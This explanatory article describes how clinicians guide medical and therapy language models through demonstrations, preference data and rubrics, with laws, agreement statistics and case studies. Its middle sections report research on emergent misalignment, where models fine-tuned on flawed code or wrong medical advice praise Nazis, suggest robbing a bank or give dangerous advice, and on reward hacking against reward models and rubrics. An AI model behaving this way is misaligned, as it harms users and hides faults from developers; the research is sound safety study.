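# How clinicians and care experts guide and correct language models, and whether it works

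## What experts contribute and where it enters a model's development

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask these models medical and emotional questions, and some clinicians use them for tasks such as note-taking. Companies and researchers who build models for such purposes often bring in domain experts, who have professional training and practice in the field where the model will be used, such as psychiatrists, nurses and special-education teachers. These experts write example answers, compare the model's attempts, draft rules and correct mistakes. Expert steering means any use of their work or judgement to change how a model behaves.

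Developers consult clinicians because someone who has treated suicidal patients plausibly knows better than a software engineer how to reply to one. It is harder to tell whether that knowledge reaches the model, and whether patients are better off when it does. Much depends on when in development the expert gets involved.

### From raw text to a working product

Development starts with pretraining. Engineers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters (GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion). At each position in the text the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Srivastava and Aggarwal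 (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

At this stage, training raises the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token given all the tokens before it. This objective doesn't measure truth or safety, so a fluent falsehood can score as well as a fact. Experts have little to do here beyond advising on which textbooks and guidelines to include, and a few thousand good pages are a tiny part of the training data.

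The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are demonstrations, which pair messages with answers that a person wrote for the model to imitate. In medicine, these may be clinical dialogues or answers based on treatment guidelines, according to Medeiros Neto, Barros and colleagues (2026) in their systematic review, *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations*. They also warn that some researchers claim to have pretrained a model when they had fine-tuned an existing one.

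Suppose a user writes that she stopped her lithium two weeks ago and feels wonderful. Lithium is a standard drug for bipolar disorder, and stopping it suddenly raises the risk of relapse. A psychiatrist writing a demonstration answer might ask how much she is sleeping, explain that feeling wonderful can be an early sign of mania, and urge her to call her prescriber that day. Fine-tuning makes each token of this answer more probable after similar messages. But because it works token by token, Srivastava and Aggarwal point out, it improves qualities of the whole answer, such as safety, only indirectly, unless the data represent those qualities well enough. A model can learn the psychiatrist's tone without learning to ask about sleep.

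Training against a reward works on the answer as a whole. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two or more answers to the same message and a judge picks the better one. A collection of such verdicts is called preference data. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that reproduces the verdicts. In the common formulation, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

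1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The original model now writes many fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers add a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned starting point. Without it the model can degenerate into gibberish that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which the score rises and the behaviour does not improve.

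An expert can compare the answers directly or write a rubric, a list of criteria with points, which a language model (the model grader) applies in place of a human judge. In Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, an expert could draft the principles. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization), but the expert's task is the same. Experts in this field usually cannot use a program to check the answers for them. Developers can reward a model automatically when its code runs or its sum is correct, but no such check exists for the reply to the woman who stopped her lithium.

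Reward training is attractive because several thousand expert comparisons can determine the scores of millions of later answers, but the experts' mistakes can spread just as widely.

Developers can also steer a finished model without changing its parameters by placing instructions ahead of the user's message, which is called prompt engineering. *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from Stanford University, names prompt engineering and fine-tuning as the ways to adapt a model to psychotherapy. A psychiatrist could write an instruction telling the model to ask any user who reports stopping a prescribed drug when they stopped and whether the prescriber knows. This instruction takes minutes to write or change, but it applies only to the product whose prompt includes it, and models often fail to follow complex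 instructions precisely. Experts may also draft a behaviour guide, a longer description of wanted and unwanted replies in one kind of conversation, which developers can use in the prompt, in training or in grading.

Developers test models before release, often with automatic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These are cheap to run, but their scores can mislead. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites a finding that subtle changes to *HumanEval*, a benchmark of programming problems, cut the scores of 51 models by 39.4% on average, which suggests that the models were overfitted to the benchmark. In human evaluation, experts set the reference standard for a task and judge the model's output against it, and they may notice a dangerous omission that an automatic measure misses. Either kind of test steers the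 model only if developers act on the results.

Experts still have work to do once people are using the product. Stade and colleagues want developers and clinicians to systematically collect data on adverse events, including cases where a model behaves unexpectedly or fails to detect a high-risk situation. When a clinician corrects a bad reply, developers can use the correction as a new demonstration, comparison or line in the prompt.

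### Steering a model and supervising its output

Clinicians can steer a model or supervise it. A psychiatrist who writes demonstrations is steering the model, because they change what it tends to say in all later conversations. Reading each draft before a patient sees it is supervision, which protects that patient but doesn't change the model. Discussions of keeping clinicians "in the loop" often conflate the two, but they fail in different ways. A model steered to respond well 99 times in 100 will still give a bad reply about once in 100 times. A supervisor can catch that reply, but only if they have time to read it.

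How much each expert contribution matters depends on how the model is used. Stade and colleagues adapt a scheme from self-driving cars to distinguish three degrees of integration into psychotherapy. Assistive models do low-risk, concrete tasks, such as collecting information about symptoms. Collaborative models suggest treatment steps for a therapist to review. Fully autonomous models would assess a patient, choose an intervention and deliver a course of therapy without direct oversight.

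Supervision takes a lot of time even where it is possible. Stade and colleagues expect that assistive systems may add to therapists' workload because they need so much supervision, and that reviewing a collaborative system's suggestions may take up the time the system was meant to save. Worse, a therapist short of time may pass on suggestions without properly assessing them. In a fully autonomous system, no clinician checks a reply before the patient sees it, so safety in the moment depends on steering and on any automatic safeguards the developer has built.

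### Why ordinary feedback falls short in care

Most consumer products improve through feedback from users, who press a thumbs-up button and keep coming back or leave, and from paid raters without special training, who compare answers. This works tolerably for recipes and holiday plans but less well in care, partly because the conversations that matter most are rare. If one conversation in a thousand involves a user in danger, a random sample of 5,000 will include about five. A model that mishandles all five still scores 99.9% if it handles the rest well. Experts can help by deliberately writing many more dangerous cases than a random sample would contain.

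Delayed outcomes are also hard to judge. A rater takes a minute or so to assess the reply to the woman who stopped her lithium, but she may relapse weeks later, after many other conversations and events. The delay makes it hard to tell which earlier action led to the outcome, a difficulty that reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. Some slow effects are still unknown. Stade and colleagues note that people can form something like a therapeutic bond with a chatbot, but it is unclear whether such bonds last or cause harm later. An expert's judgement stands in for the missing outcome, as a fallible forecast by someone who has seen how similar cases end.

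The written conversation also leaves out much of what a clinician would observe. In person, a psychiatrist would notice that the woman speaks fast, cannot sit still and has not slept, but the model receives only the two cheerful sentences she typed. Stade and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models cannot pick up nonverbal behaviour, and that a fully autonomous system might fail to take account of a patient's past suicidality or life circumstances. Experts who rate transcripts also see only the text, but they can point out what is missing and therefore which question to ask before giving advice.

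The user may prefer a reply that congratulates her on listening to her body, and if developers train on her approval, they teach the model to congratulate. Chatlani, in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*, describes chatbots as agreeable by design and calls this potentially dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts. This is a reporter's characterisation, not a measurement of how often users prefer harmful replies. Stade and colleagues argue that engagement, the amount that people use a product, need not go with any clinically meaningful change, and that heavy daily use of a depression chatbot may even be a sign that it is too engaging. They want developers to train for clinical effectiveness and safety, which are much harder to measure than clicks.

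### Who asks for expert involvement

Stade and colleagues recommend that product developers build evidence-based psychotherapy expertise into their models and comprehensively evaluate effectiveness and safety. The expertise should be evidence-based because a model that uses poorly supported techniques may do harm even if many therapists helped develop it. Stade and colleagues also propose six criteria for judging whether a product is ready for patients (safety, privacy, equity, engagement, effectiveness and implementation), to be applied before large-scale release and repeatedly afterwards, but companies don't have to follow any of these recommendations.

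Utah has gone a step further. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), usually cited by the bill number HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025 and regulates mental health chatbots. It mentions therapists' part in development, but in a roundabout way. Every supplier must disclose that the chatbot is not human, may not sell users' health information and faces limits on advertising. No supplier has to consult a therapist. A supplier who does so can, however, claim an affirmative defence, which is a set of facts that a defendant may prove in order to escape liability. The defence covers certain actions under the state's professional licensing law, and it has several conditions:

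- The supplier has a written policy, has filed it with the state and was complying with it at the time of the alleged violation.
- The policy describes how the supplier "ensures that licensed mental health therapists are involved in the development and review process".
- The policy also describes testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist.
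- The supplier keeps documentation of the underlying models and the training data, among other things.

The legislators did not specify how many therapists a supplier needs, when they must take part or whether the supplier must follow their advice. As written, the clause on involvement could cover a team that wrote thousands of demonstrations or a single therapist who reviewed a prompt. The testing condition looks much more demanding, since a supplier would need some estimate of the risk of ordinary therapy for comparison.

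Colorado's legislators were more cautious. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), in force since 12 August 2026, allows a psychotherapist to help develop, test or evaluate an AI system solely for research, under the oversight of a registered ethics board, and only if nobody offers the system to consumers. The official summary words this as a permission and does not say whether a therapist may help a company with a product for sale. Colorado also requires a therapist to review and approve any treatment plan that an AI system generates.

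That last requirement is supervision, as is most of what other American states have enacted. According to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, Maine, like Colorado, lets AI draft treatment plans if a clinician approves them, while Nevada generally limits therapists to administrative uses. The stated aim of Vermont's 2026 act on AI in mental health services is to ensure that such services are delivered by professionals "and not independently by artificial intelligence systems". In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 903, on 30 September 2026, partly because it would have required clinicians to approve even routine screening decisions. The debate in the states is mainly about who signs off on care, with far less attention to who shapes the model beforehand.

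At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has so far only sought views on a "competency-based" approach to devices that use generative AI (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It has invited clinicians, among others, to comment by 19 October 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explicitly states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

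### Measuring whether experts agree

Two psychiatrists may well disagree about a reply, and when they do, it matters which of them a developer asks. Laws and policy briefs are written as if expertise were uniform. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent judges give the same rating to the same answer. The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of answers that the judges rate the same.

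Raw agreement flatters the judges, because two people who rated at random would also coincide now and then. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

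Suppose that two judges rate 200 answers, and each calls 60% of them acceptable.

| | Judge B: acceptable | Judge B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: acceptable | 95 | 25 | 120 |
| Judge A: unacceptable | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The two judges agree on 95 + 55 = 150 answers, or 75%. If each had still rated 60% of the answers "acceptable" but chosen them at random, both would have said "acceptable" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and "unacceptable" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for 52% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.23 / 0.48, or about 0.48, which means their agreement is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate", though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

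Correcting for chance agreement matters most when dangerous replies are rare. Suppose two judges screen 1,000 replies and each flags 20 as dangerous, but only 5 replies are on both lists. The judges agree on 97% of the replies, but chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.23. Of the 35 replies that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 5. A developer who reported only the 97% would hide serious disagreement about the cases the experts were hired to judge.

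Kappa measures how consistently experts agree, not whether they are right. Psychiatrists from the same clinic may agree closely and share a mistake, and a low kappa sometimes means only that the developer asked them a vague question.

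## Experts write example answers for training

The most direct way for experts to steer a model is to write demonstrations, which are example answers that the model learns to imitate. A nurse or psychiatrist can write them without knowing how the model is built.

### From a list of cases to a trained model

Developers first choose the cases. They can sample questions from real users, take topics from a clinical guideline, or ask experts to recall dangerous cases that a sample would mostly miss. One expert then writes an answer to each question, and a second checks it for errors, omissions and wording that a patient could misread.

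Cross-checking improves the answers but makes agreement harder to measure, because once two experts have edited each other's work until both are satisfied, nobody can tell how much they agreed at the start. To measure that, a developer would need both experts to answer or rate some of the same questions separately before they confer.

Engineers then train the model on the finished pairs by lowering a quantity called the loss. If x is the user's message and y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the expert's answer, the loss for that answer is

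L = −(1/T) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave the expert's next token, given the message and the expert's answer up to that point. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss usually covers only the answer. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for example, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) leave out the user's words and any earlier turns, so the model is trained to answer questions rather than write them.

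Suppose the psychiatrist's reply to the woman who stopped her lithium begins "How much are you sleeping", and that each word is one token. Before training, the model gives these five words probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.10. Their contributions to the loss are 3.00, 0.92, 0.51, 0.05 and 2.30, an average of about 1.36. "How" and "sleeping", which reflect the psychiatrist's choices to ask a question first and to ask about sleep, account for 78% of the total. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over all the examples, in small batches.

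The same formula counts every token equally, whether or not a patient's safety depends on it. If the model gives a probability of 0.02 to the word "not" in a warning against doubling a dose, that adds just 0.04 to the average loss of a 100-token answer. The loss also rises when the model favours a different answer that is just as good, because the expert wrote only one.

Small teams rarely adjust all of a model's parameters. They often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers in the model, engineers might add the product of two tables, one 5,120 by 32 and the other 32 by 5,120. They then train about 328,000 numbers instead of 26 million.

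Finally, developers test the model on cases they kept out of training. Ismail, Azman and colleagues (2026), in *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, built a model that plays patients so that Malaysian medical students can practise taking a history. They divided their 2,497 simulated patients into 1,997 for training, 250 for tuning decisions and 250 for the final test. Exchanges from one consultation share the same facts, so randomly splitting exchanges instead of patients would have put parts of the test patients' stories into the training data.

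### CARDIO

CARDIO is a model for teaching people with HIV about heart health. They have a higher risk of heart disease, partly because HIV causes chronic inflammation and some HIV drugs raise blood fats. *Interdisciplinary Development and Fine-Tuning of CARDIO, a Large Language Model* (Rullo, Maatouk and colleagues, 2025) describes how nurses, public health specialists and computer scientists at Yale University developed it.

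Rullo and colleagues gathered 868 PDF files (about 7 million tokens) from health agencies, research papers and other public sources. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, turned these into question-and-answer conversations for fine-tuning. Two experts also each wrote half of a set of question-and-answer pairs and reviewed and refined the other's half. These pairs were used in the first round of training. The researchers report 130 pairs in their dataset but do not explicitly say that the two experts wrote all of them.

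The engineers fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, using LoRA. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that avoided medical jargon and read at about a fifth-grade level (age ten). After each update, the model produced new pairs, and the two experts compared them with their own answers and judged their accuracy, clarity and fit with good clinical practice. They planned to continue until the model's answers consistently matched what they expected, and were still doing this when the article appeared.

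| Measure | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 5 | 5 | 4.16 | 5.00 |
| Ease of reading, out of 5 | 5 | 4.63 | 4.98 |
| Personalised and unbiased language, out of 5 | 5 | 4.58 | 4.98 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 6 | 8.54 | 7.17 |
| Amount of medical jargon | 0 | 4.44 | 2.92 |

The perfect accuracy score is weaker evidence than it appears, because it measures agreement with sample answers from the same experts who supplied part of the training data. Both experts co-wrote the article. Rullo and colleagues say that raters reached consistent judgements but report no kappa or similar measure of agreement, and they acknowledge that their scales are subjective and not yet standardised.

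The results also don't show what the experts' pairs contributed. The "after" column combines the effects of changes to the prompt, fine-tuning on GPT-4o's conversations, fine-tuning on the experts' pairs and the reward for simple language. The team reports no comparison with the same model trained without the experts' pairs. The reward probably accounts for much of the improvement in reading level, since it targeted that directly. No patient had yet tried the model, so nobody had measured whether patients understood its answers or acted on them.

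One printed example suggests that the scores can miss the loss of useful advice. Asked how sleep affects the heart, the original model gave a long, repetitive answer that ended with advice to keep regular bedtimes and avoid caffeine before bed. The fine-tuned model's answer is much shorter and easier to read, but it omits that advice, which is arguably the most useful part for a patient.

Ismail and colleagues had consultants review example exchanges between a doctor and a patient that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written. The consultants reviewed 59,184 of the 63,250 exchanges and gave average marks above 4.5 out of 5. The team kept 58,886, which was 298 fewer than the consultants had reviewed. Having experts review exchanges allowed a far larger dataset than having them write the exchanges would have, but the consultations were still a model's inventions, and the consultants repeatedly commented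 on incomplete probing and unrealistic patients. After fine-tuning, only another language model scored the outputs, and no clinician checked them.

### Why a few dozen answers can matter

Google's Med-PaLM gave an early sign that very few expert answers might be enough. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (a preprint in 2022, published in *Nature* in 2023), Singhal and colleagues started from Flan-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Five clinicians wrote example answers to consumer health questions and discarded the question-and-answer pairs they thought were poor, which left 40. The researchers then adjusted a short string of numbers placed before every question to make the clinicians' answers more probable, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged.

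Other clinicians then judged answers to 140 questions. The share in line with scientific consensus rose from 61.9% to 92.6%, almost the same as for answers written by clinicians, and the share that might lead to harm fell from about 30% to about 6%. But the share with incorrect or inappropriate content rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.7%, compared with 1.4% for the clinicians' answers. Training on forty examples made the model answer more like a doctor but did not add to its medical knowledge. Google's next version, Med-PaLM 2 (2023), used a stronger base model and full fine-tuning on a mixture of mostly exam questions, with a few dozen expert-written answers. Physicians preferred its answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

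In *LIMA* (2023), a study outside medicine, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of comparisons. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggested that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it the format and manner to use when answering users.

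This would explain why small sets work. A pretrained model can already continue a medical question in many ways, including in the style of a textbook, a forum argument or a careful nurse. If the experts ask about warning signs before giving advice in all 40 demonstrations, each demonstration pushes the parameters in a similar direction and the effects add up, while quirks of individual answers tend to cancel out. But 40 answers cannot supply thousands of medical facts that the model lacks.

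### Where demonstrations fall short

A small set of example answers can easily miss rare cases. CARDIO covers 13 subject areas, so 130 pairs would come to ten per area if spread evenly. Ten answers about cholesterol may well omit that patients who take cobicistat, a booster in some HIV treatments, must avoid the common statin simvastatin. The model may have learned this in pretraining, or it may describe a dangerous combination in the reassuring tone of the example answers. Developers would have to test the model on that case to find out.

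Models also copy manner more easily than judgement. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. Similarly, a clinical example answer records the question a psychiatrist asked, but usually not the ones she rejected or the detail in the message that decided her choice. Experts can partly make up for this by writing pairs of nearly identical cases that need different answers, such as one user who has stopped lithium and another who has stopped a vitamin.

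Writing such pairs worsens the third problem, the amount of expert time needed. If a careful answer takes 20 minutes to write, 130 answers take about 43 hours, which two people can manage. At that rate, writing as many exchanges as Ismail and colleagues' consultants reviewed would take one person nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Some teams have experts write large amounts (clinicians wrote dialogues for Therabot, a therapy chatbot that later went through a trial), but many let a model write and ask experts to check, so the quality of the examples depends much more on the checking.

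### Training on wrong medical advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws changed its behaviour far outside programming. The model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, for example. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users intend.

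Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tried the experiment with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts, counting a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, for example, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

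About ten of the 44 prompts concerned health, so some of the test overlapped with the training subject for the copy trained on wrong health advice. Later work separates the two more strictly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a model trained on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers in 360 of 1,344 replies (26.8%) to prompts outside that field.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest models that show the effect. According to Wang and colleagues, they found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one of their published models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter trained on bad medical advice. Researchers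 check coherence because a badly damaged model also produces alarming nonsense. Usually, a model grader scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and researchers count it as misaligned only if alignment is below 30 and coherence is at least 50.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters a model learns in pretraining. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters and that grew stronger in all the misaligned copies. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. On this account, a shift towards a malicious character is an easy way to lower the loss in training because it makes thousands of wrong answers more probable at once, and the model also takes on the character's other habits.

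Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that training on bad examples changes a model's whole character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found that models misbehaved less on prompts that were less similar to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal representations (an average correlation of −0.73). Changing the format of the examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. If they are right, bad medical examples do most harm on prompts that resemble requests for advice, and most people would use a medical chatbot to ask for advice.

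The effect is also far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and saw the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often avoided the problem. In a medical version of the experiment, early stopping prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Smaller models can still be affected, as the 14-billion-parameter results show, and the two research groups used different training data and tests.

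### How far correct data repairs the damage

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the effect by briefly fine-tuning the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code again, this time on correct answers. After 35 steps, with about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers did not try this repair on a model trained on wrong medical advice.

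A model may also still give misaligned answers after it does well on standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on up to 10,000 harmless examples. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard questions, but when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as code, 0.41% were still misaligned. The pattern was much stronger when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. They trained one model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who has corrected a model's bad advice about insulin, for example, should therefore test the model with questions about diabetes as well as general safety questions.

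### What experts need to check

The wrong answers in these experiments were deliberate, and often every answer was wrong. The results don't suggest that a conscientious expert who gets one answer in a hundred wrong would turn a model malicious. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, although the internal pattern they associate with it was already stronger at 5%. They warn that 25% is not a safe limit. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data at a rate of 1%, and scores on a test of honesty under pressure fell by 25% in one model and 8% in another. But their results are noisy, and on a separate test of deception, one model did better with 5% bad data than with none.

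Removing some of the bad examples may have very little effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its test answers were then misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this, and training on a random 5% (about 295 examples) produced roughly the same misalignment as training on the whole set. An expert who spots one bad batch should therefore check everything from the same source.

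An expert can check for a serious problem by reading a random sample of the answers, but the sample has to be larger than one might expect. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, an expert who reads 20 will find at least one error more than 99% of the time. If 1% are wrong, an expert who reads 100 has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and would have to read about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

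Software can do part of the sorting. Paulo and colleagues found that WildGuard, an automatic detector of harmful text, separated good advice from bad almost perfectly. But the bad advice was on everyday subjects, and a model had written it to be wrong on purpose. Such a detector may well pass a polite answer that gives an outdated blood pressure target. Since subtle errors did at least as much damage as crude ones in Wang and colleagues' tests, experts' time is best spent on plausible answers that a detector would miss.

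In a project of CARDIO's size, two experts can read every pair they wrote. The conversations that GPT-4o generated for the same training are a greater risk. Rullo and colleagues mention expert curation but do not say how many of those conversations an expert read.

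## Experts write the criteria by which answers are scored

Training on demonstrations penalises good answers that differ from the expert's. Experts can avoid this by judging the model's own answers, either by comparing them in pairs or by writing a rubric for scoring them.

### Learning from comparisons

Suppose a psychiatrist reads two replies to the woman who stopped her lithium and has to pick one. The reward model gives the replies scores r_A and r_B and predicts her choice with the formula introduced earlier, often written as

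P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If r_A is 2.0 and r_B is 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability that she prefers A is about 0.82. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for her actual choice, so it is 0.20 if she picks A and 1.70 if she picks B. Training then raises the score of the answer she chose relative to the other, with a larger change when the predicted probability of her choice was lower.

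This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5. The reward model therefore learns which reply is better but not whether either is safe, and if both are dangerous, it still scores the less dangerous one higher.

The gap can also reflect disagreement. If two of three psychiatrists prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.69, where the formula gives a probability of two thirds. If the developer records only the majority's choice, training keeps widening the gap as if all three had agreed.

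The psychiatrist may have picked A because it asks about sleep, but the choice doesn't record that reason, and A may also be longer and have neater headings. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up such superficial features and need large numbers of comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the true quality of the answers rose and then fell as training against a reward model continued.

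### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric states the reasons explicitly. For the woman who stopped her lithium, a psychiatrist might write three criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Urges her to contact her prescriber today | +10 |
| Asks how much she is sleeping | +5 |
| Tells her to restart her old dose on her own | −8 |

A model grader reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. The usual score is

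score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

A reply that urges her to contact her prescriber but also tells her to restart her old dose earns 10 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 15, or 13%. A reply that only asks about sleep scores 5 out of 15, or 33%. If the total is negative, developers usually set the score to zero.

Small changes to the formula can matter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a version that also gives credit for every penalty avoided. The first reply would then score 10 out of 23, or 43%, and a blank page would score 8 out of 23, or 35%. (The criteria in their own data all had positive points, so the problem did not arise.)

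Engineers often train on these scores using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, typically 8 or 16, and the grader scores them all. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. A criterion that all the answers meet therefore has no effect on training, however medically important it is.

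### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for scoring the answers, each worth positive or negative points. Most of these apply to a single conversation. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many conversations and cover things like whether an answer clearly refers an emergency to emergency care.

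OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades answers against the criteria. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians grade model answers against the 34 consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which uses HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, counts 29,511 answers and 60,896 grades from physicians in this set, about two per answer. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, which averages the grader's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a modest standard because physicians often disagree on these criteria. The check is also only weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

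When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI also released HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations that most models handled badly.

HealthBench's physicians decided both what to reward and how many points to give. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark built from treatment guidelines, criticises them for not explaining why one item matters more than another and for not formally linking the points to the strength of the medical evidence. The criticism is fair, although guidelines don't settle how many points a calm tone should earn compared with a correct dose.

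### ClinAlign

OpenAI designed HealthBench to test models. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to train models with clinicians' rubrics without asking the clinicians to write each one from scratch. The researchers work at the Chinese technology company Ant Group and two universities.

Lyu and colleagues began with 103,575 questions from real users, each with two models' answers, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each medical question, and the researchers used the majority's choice. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. The researchers report a kappa of 0.47, but with only two options, this much unanimity implies a kappa of about 0.40 at most. Either way, the physicians agreed only moderately.

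For each question, GPT-5.1 received both answers and the physicians' choice, then drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked wrong or vague criteria and noted missing ones, and a second checked the changes. If the two physicians disagreed, the rubric went through another round. In the first round, 75.3% of the rubrics passed, and none needed more than three rounds.

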